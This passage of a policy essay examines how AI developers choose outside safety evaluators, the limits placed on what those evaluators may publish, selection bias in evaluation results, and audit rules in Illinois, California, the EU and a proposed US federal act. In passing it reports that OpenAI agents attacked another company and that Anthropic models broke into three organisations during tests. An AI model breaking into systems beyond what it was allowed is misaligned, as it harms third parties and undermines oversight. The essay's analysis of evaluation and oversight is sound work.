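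Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI has brought in credible partners for valuable investigations without being forced to, but he insists that the result doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its obligations under the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. He thinks this omission suggests a retreat to a weaker promise, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards the stronger one. Transluce's planned return in 2027 gives that hope some support, but the details aren't settled.

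Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference for adverse selection is that a bank can't choose its government examiners or negotiate what they may read.

### What the public hears

Developers have fought hardest over what evaluators can publish. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The problem is real for the companies, because an evaluator may need to justify a finding with the same training details that a competitor would most like to know.

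OpenAI agreed to very different terms for its two summer exercises. After the monitoring pilot, it received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this, so the public had to trust OpenAI on a question that an outside evaluation is supposed to settle.

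For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also took no payment for the work, as noze points out in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Some readers still objected that no report is independent if its subject can edit it and decide whether the evaluators may return. That objection is too strong for this report, which revealed a good deal that embarrassed OpenAI, but it is a fair concern about future ones.

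Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access. METR was the only third-tier evaluator when Anthropic announced the scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories.

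SecureBio is in the first tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review. There is nothing wrong with testing a partnership before expanding it, but the prospect of better terms gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in its review. Transluce is in much the same position at OpenAI, because its fuller assessment in 2027 depends on terms that OpenAI hasn't yet agreed to.

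OpenAI's agreements allow redaction but let evaluators describe its effects. Apollo, for example, can say how a redaction limits its conclusions, even when it can't show the evidence behind them. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it establishes the fact for itself or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

This allows a small version of unravelling, because readers might take a refusal as a sign of bad news. How strong a sign it is depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose Apollo makes 100 requests, 10 of which concern something damaging, and OpenAI refuses 9 of those 10. If it also refuses 9 of the 90 harmless requests, half of all refusals concern something damaging. If it refuses 45 of the harmless ones, only a sixth do. A developer that is secretive about everything can therefore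 hide bad news more easily than one that is usually open. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many requests it made and how many OpenAI refused.

Transluce works under the most restrictive publication rule. It can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about any such model, so the public will hear only about models that OpenAI has already released. The Hugging Face breach, however, made people worry about what happens before release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. This arrangement is a useful safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule the company's management, but outsiders won't know what the committee was told.

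In its September principles, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because it keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense for a finding about a company's practices, because nobody can exploit such a finding.

Payment doesn't explain which evaluators got more freedom to publish. OpenAI pays Apollo, which will publish two reports and can say what was left out of them, but it doesn't pay Transluce, which can't publish anything about internal-only models. Two contracts prove very little, but the comparison fits the evidence from Italy, where auditors became stricter without any change in the rules on pay.

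The clearest documented case of a developer choosing which results to publish is still Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 variants this way. The ranking's rules allowed private testing, so Meta could see the scores before choosing.

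If chance errors in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points from luck on average, while the better of two would gain less than 6. Developers that have the resources to test many variants therefore get an advantage even when everyone follows the same rules.

Meta may also have learned something useful from comparing the variants. But the variant it promoted was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Chatbot Arena's operators later said that Meta should have made this clearer. Users who relied on the ranking were misled about the product, even though the ranking accurately measured the version Meta submitted.

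Meta's use of Chatbot Arena shows that a leading developer will run many private tests when the rules permit it and a good result is worth money. It doesn't show that Meta or any other developer selects safety results in the same way, because Chatbot Arena measures popularity, and developers have more to gain from a high rank there than from most safety tests. Nobody outside the companies can count how many safety evaluations have gone unpublished.

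### What the choices reveal about the developers

In a critique of licensing, Scholl predicts that developers will choose the most lenient evaluator they can find. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't done this for their most closely watched evaluations. Suppose a developer that wants to signal safety would choose a well-regarded evaluator 90% of the time, and one that wants an easy pass would do so 30% of the time. Two such choices would then be 9 to 1 evidence that a developer wants to signal safety rather than get an easy pass.

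It is much harder to rule out a cleverer kind of shopping, in which a developer hires a famous evaluator for its name and gets a favourable result by controlling the scope, the access or the report. Such a developer might choose well-regarded evaluators 80% of the time, in which case two such choices would favour signalling by only 1.3 to 1. Reaching odds of 19 to 1 would take about 25 developers all making the same choice independently, and only about five companies build the most advanced models. Even OpenAI's and Anthropic's choices aren't independent, because OpenAI made its pledge in response to Anthropic's.

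We can learn a little more from the limits on access and publication. We would expect them from a developer with something to hide, but also from a company that has valuable secrets, has never had outsiders on its internal systems for months, and knows that the same evaluators work for its main rival. Both explanations could be true of the same company. Anthropic set looser limits for METR than OpenAI set for anyone, which suggests that protecting secrets doesn't require limits as tight as OpenAI's. The difference isn't good evidence that Anthropic's models are safer, since the companies may weigh the risk of leaks or the value of good publicity differently.

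The timing fits Gill and Sgroi's prediction that firms volunteer for tough tests when their customers distrust them. OpenAI let outside evaluators in after its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. If distrust was the main reason, developers may want easier evaluations once it fades. Multi-year contracts would guard against this better than a pilot of a few weeks.

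Future events could distinguish between the explanations better than the choices made so far. If Apollo or METR publishes a damaging report and OpenAI then renews the agreement with more access, that would be fairly strong evidence that OpenAI wants a strict evaluator. If OpenAI instead replaces the critic or narrows the next assignment, the explanation based on control would become much more plausible. Outsiders could also watch whether SecureBio's promotion to a higher tier depends on how critical its review is, although one case would be weak evidence.

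### Who is missing from the record

The public record is a selected sample because it contains the agreements that companies announced, but little about evaluators who asked for access and got no answer, evaluators who declined because the terms were too weak, or informal trials that a developer ended before anyone wrote a report. If strict evaluators are more likely to be refused, the record will make developers look more willing to face scrutiny than they are. It will also make the typical contract look better than it is if evaluators with high standards are more likely to announce their terms.

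The record also includes few smaller developers and few developers outside the United States. They may have less to spend on evaluations and face less pressure from journalists. The theory suggests that unknown developers have more to gain from a strict evaluator than famous ones do. This can't be checked against the record, because the companies whose choices are documented are among the best known in the world.

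Evaluators outside rich countries often contribute to evaluations but rarely control them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main tests, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Across the 12 projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computers, money or model access needed to run them had partial independence at most.

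A developer's choice of evaluator affects which faults are found. For example, a model might refuse to help with a scam in English but agree in Kiswahili, and a well-regarded evaluator in California or London could easily miss this. The developer may not know about the problem either, but its users in Kenya would be no better protected than if it had chosen that evaluator to avoid finding it.

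## What current laws and agreements say about who picks the evaluator

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois law, the developer picks and pays the auditor. California's two new laws, the main federal bill and the European Union's code of practice also leave the choice to the developer, though they differ on whom it may choose and who sees the findings.

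### The main provisions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it, and assesses the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model.

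California's governor signed two laws in September 2026. The first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. AI Frontiers describes a version of the bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability, but under the final law a court may treat an audit only as relevant evidence. The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells an audit of an AI company's compliance with California law must be registered.

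The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor every year on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. Very large ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it in a House committee in September 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. BillTrack50 reports that the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers, so it could replace the Illinois audit.

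The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them but doesn't require outside evaluators. Signatories promise to use qualified external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

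| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, audits from 2028 | Bill | Law, criteria due by 2028 | Law, registration from 2029 | In use, voluntary |
| Is an examination compulsory? | Yes, every year | Yes, at least every six months | No | No | For signatories, with two exceptions |
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | The developer, from registered auditors | The developer |
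| Who pays? | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer may | Not stated, but auditors may charge a fee | Not stated |
| What qualifies an evaluator? | Competence and no financial interest | A federal licence | State designation for expertise and independence | Registration and independence | Expertise, security and confidentiality |
| Must the developer disclose failed or abandoned audits? | Failed ones, once signed | Failed ones, once reported | No | No | Available reports only |
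| Who sees the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | The federal government in full, the public with redactions | Not stated | The client | The EU's AI Office |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is harder to compare because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards the accord, but it decided whom to invite, whom to pay and what terms to offer.

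Other states are trying similar ideas. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has created a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verification organisations. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully shield it. The limit of five would give developers less opportunity to shop around than an open register like California's.

### Staying unexamined

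Illinois requires large developers to be audited, but the fine for going without an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer that just meets the $500 million threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours. Bad publicity and a lawsuit from the attorney general would probably worry it more than the fine.

The FRONTIER Act would also charge up to $1 million, but for each day a violation continued. A year without a verifier could therefore cost $365 million, more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company at the bill's $5 billion threshold. That would be a serious deterrent for such a company, but less so for one earning ten times as much.

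The two texts also cover different companies. The federal bill's lower tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, so a laboratory that earned $100 million a year and had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have to hire an auditor. The Illinois audit requirement would not apply to that laboratory. The federal threshold seems better for safety, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

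An Illinois developer can comply with the law and still release a model that no outsider has tested. The developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer must report how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it decides how much to promise. If half of the 20 unsafe models in the 100-developer example came from companies that followed undemanding frameworks, an auditor that caught every broken promise would still miss those 10 models. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit of a lenient evaluator by writing a lenient framework.

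The federal verifier would have a broader job, because it would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate. It would also have to report within seven days if a new capability or a change to the model invalidated an earlier favourable finding. An Illinois auditor has no such duty, and a developer could release several models between yearly audits.

The EU code comes closer than the American texts to requiring outside tests of the models themselves, but its exceptions depend partly on the developer's judgment. The developer is the first to assess whether a new model is as safe as an old one, and it uses knowledge that outsiders lack. It could also offer terms so poor that no qualified evaluator accepts, then claim the exception for developers that can't find one. It would have to justify this claim to the AI Office and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding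 whether the risk is acceptable. These conditions make the exceptions harder to abuse if the AI Office checks the justifications. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

California doesn't require a developer to have its models examined. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law's framework voluntary. A developer might still hire a designated organisation to strengthen its position in court, but a developer that expects a bad report would have little reason to ask for one.

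### Moving to a lenient evaluator

Illinois's law does little to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor that meets its requirements. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of advanced models, which a large consultancy could probably achieve by hiring a few specialists. No public body has to approve the auditor in advance or repeat its work. The penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that overlooks a problem faces no penalty under the law itself.

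The law forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the findings. But it doesn't define "financial interest." Shares would surely count, but it's less clear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would. These rules also don't address adverse selection.

If all 100 developers in the example chose the lenient evaluator, Illinois would require them all to be audited and still lose more than half of the possible benefit.

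AB 1405 adds some useful rules on independence. An auditor can't review a system that it helped to build, and its staff can't look for a job with the client while they work on the audit. It also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit while employed by the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them accept a job as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the client, even without discussing the job during the audit.

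Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's quality. An auditor must describe its services and explain its methods, but it doesn't have to pass a test, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead of the law's independence rules. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the law, but it would be hard to prove that using weak tests is a violation.

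Once both California laws are fully in force, developers may be able to choose between auditors that are only registered and auditors that the state has also designated for their expertise. Courts and customers could learn something from that choice if the criteria for designation are demanding, but they will learn almost nothing if nearly every registered auditor qualifies.

The FRONTIER Act has the strongest protection against lenient evaluators. An organisation applying for a licence to verify models would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The government could revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The organisation could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer didn't make. This defence would give verifiers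 a good reason to put problems in writing, much as the vigilant incentive in the model by Bova and colleagues rewards regulators for looking carefully.

But the bill leaves room for leniency in its definition of acceptable safety, which requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $10 billion in benefits and could cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. A verifier that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 expects $5 billion of harm and passes the model, while one that puts it at 1 in 400 expects $12.5 billion and fails it. Since nobody could show that either estimate is wrong, a developer could pick the more lenient verifier without picking an obviously bad one.

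The bill would also make licensed verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may persuade cautious organisations to enter the market, but it would leave the threat of losing a licence as almost the only check on verifiers, and governments would find it hard to revoke a popular verifier's licence.

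### An unfavourable draft in Illinois

Suppose a developer hires an auditor in March 2028. In September, the auditor concludes in a draft that the developer released a model before completing tests that its own framework required, and the developer wants a different auditor.

If the first auditor signs its report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer can hire a second auditor and publish the second report too, but it can't withdraw the first. It therefore has a strong reason to act before the first auditor signs.

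The law has no rule about drafts or changing auditors. The 30-day deadline runs from receipt of the audit report, which the lead auditor must sign. An unsigned draft therefore probably does not count as a report, although no court has decided this. The developer can end the contract, pay for the work and hire someone else. It has time to do this because the law requires it to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

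Avoiding the fine could be enough to justify switching auditors. The draft describes a breach of the developer's framework, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. If the second auditor is as likely to miss a problem as the lenient evaluator in the 100-developer example, it has a 60% chance of missing this one. Switching would then save the developer up to $600,000 on average, more than a $500,000 second audit would cost. Avoiding a damaging public report could be worth far more.

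The developer might get a favourable report without dismissing the auditor. The report must describe whether the company has "substantially complied," and an auditor that fears losing its client could decide that releasing one model too early was a minor deviation. Nobody outside the two organisations would see the report's earlier wording.

Several other parts of the law make a switch riskier:

- The second auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. It could ask whether an earlier auditor had started work and demand the draft, though the law doesn't require it to ask.
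- Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards." American standards for company accounts expect a new auditor to seek the client's permission to question its predecessor, including one that left before finishing. If that practice applies to AI audits, a refusal would be a clear warning, but the law doesn't settle whether it does.
- A developer can't make materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. If it announced full compliance while holding a draft that reported a breach, it would have difficulty showing that it had acted in good faith. It would have a better defence if it had sound reasons to think the first auditor was wrong.
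- Employees who work on these risks can tell the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law, and the developer can't punish them for it. They could report the early release and mention the draft.

The dismissed auditor has no duty to tell the state anything, and its contract may require confidentiality. If the new auditor doesn't ask and no employee speaks up, the public will see only the favourable report. Readers would assume the developer passed on its first attempt, although a pass after a failure is much weaker evidence of safety.

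Illinois could fix this while still letting developers choose their auditors. It could require developers to tell the state within a few days whenever an auditor leaves before signing, and require the auditor to explain why separately. American listed companies already have to announce a change of auditor. The state agency that administers the Illinois law can recommend amendments in its yearly reports, but the first isn't due until January 2029, a year after the audits begin.

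The federal bill would make the same manoeuvre harder for very large developers. A licensed verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and could report more often than every six months if it chose to. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The verifier could also refer violations to the attorney general. A developer might still dismiss a verifier after seeing an informal draft, since the bill's section on verification doesn't restrict this. But the government would probably notice, because the developer has to name its verifier after each assessment, and officials could then order an extra assessment.

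Under California's AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client and keeps its records for ten years. Those records might help an investigator who already suspected a problem, but they wouldn't alert anyone to a failed audit. The EU code requires signatories to send the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, but this doesn't cover evaluations that a developer stops before anyone writes a report.

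### Why lawmakers leave the choice to developers

According to AI Frontiers, supporters of private verification argue that governments lack the expertise and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations that can improve their testing methods, instead of writing one method into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also values the bill's flexibility.

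These are good reasons to use private evaluators, but weaker reasons to let each developer pick its own. A regulator could assign organisations from the same licensed pool and still benefit from their expertise. A better argument for letting the developer choose is that it knows which specialist suits its model, but this holds only if the developer wants the model's faults found.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern. An auditor may see trade secrets, security weaknesses and details of unreleased models, and may also work for a competitor, so a developer would understandably prefer an organisation it trusts. But Illinois already lets developers limit copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on the premises, and California's agency must consider security lapses when it writes the procedures for suspending a verifier. Similar rules could protect a developer from an evaluator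 it hadn't chosen. Letting the developer reject an assigned evaluator for a specific conflict of interest would address most of the remaining concern.

Yearly audits in Illinois don't hold up any particular model, and a regulator could assign auditors months in advance, so speed is a weak reason to let developers choose them. Speed is a better reason under the EU code, where developers need evaluations of particular models and might lose weeks to a rival if they had to wait for an assignment before a release.

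Critics such as AI Frontiers still object to the conflict of interest, while some in industry worry about too much oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports pushback against the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Lawmakers who want both groups' support may find it easiest to require audits but let developers choose the auditors.

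A developer could choose an expert it trusted, protect its secrets and get a quick answer while still telling the regulator that it had dismissed the previous auditor before the audit was finished. A lawmaker who accepted all the supporters' arguments for letting developers choose could still require that disclosure.
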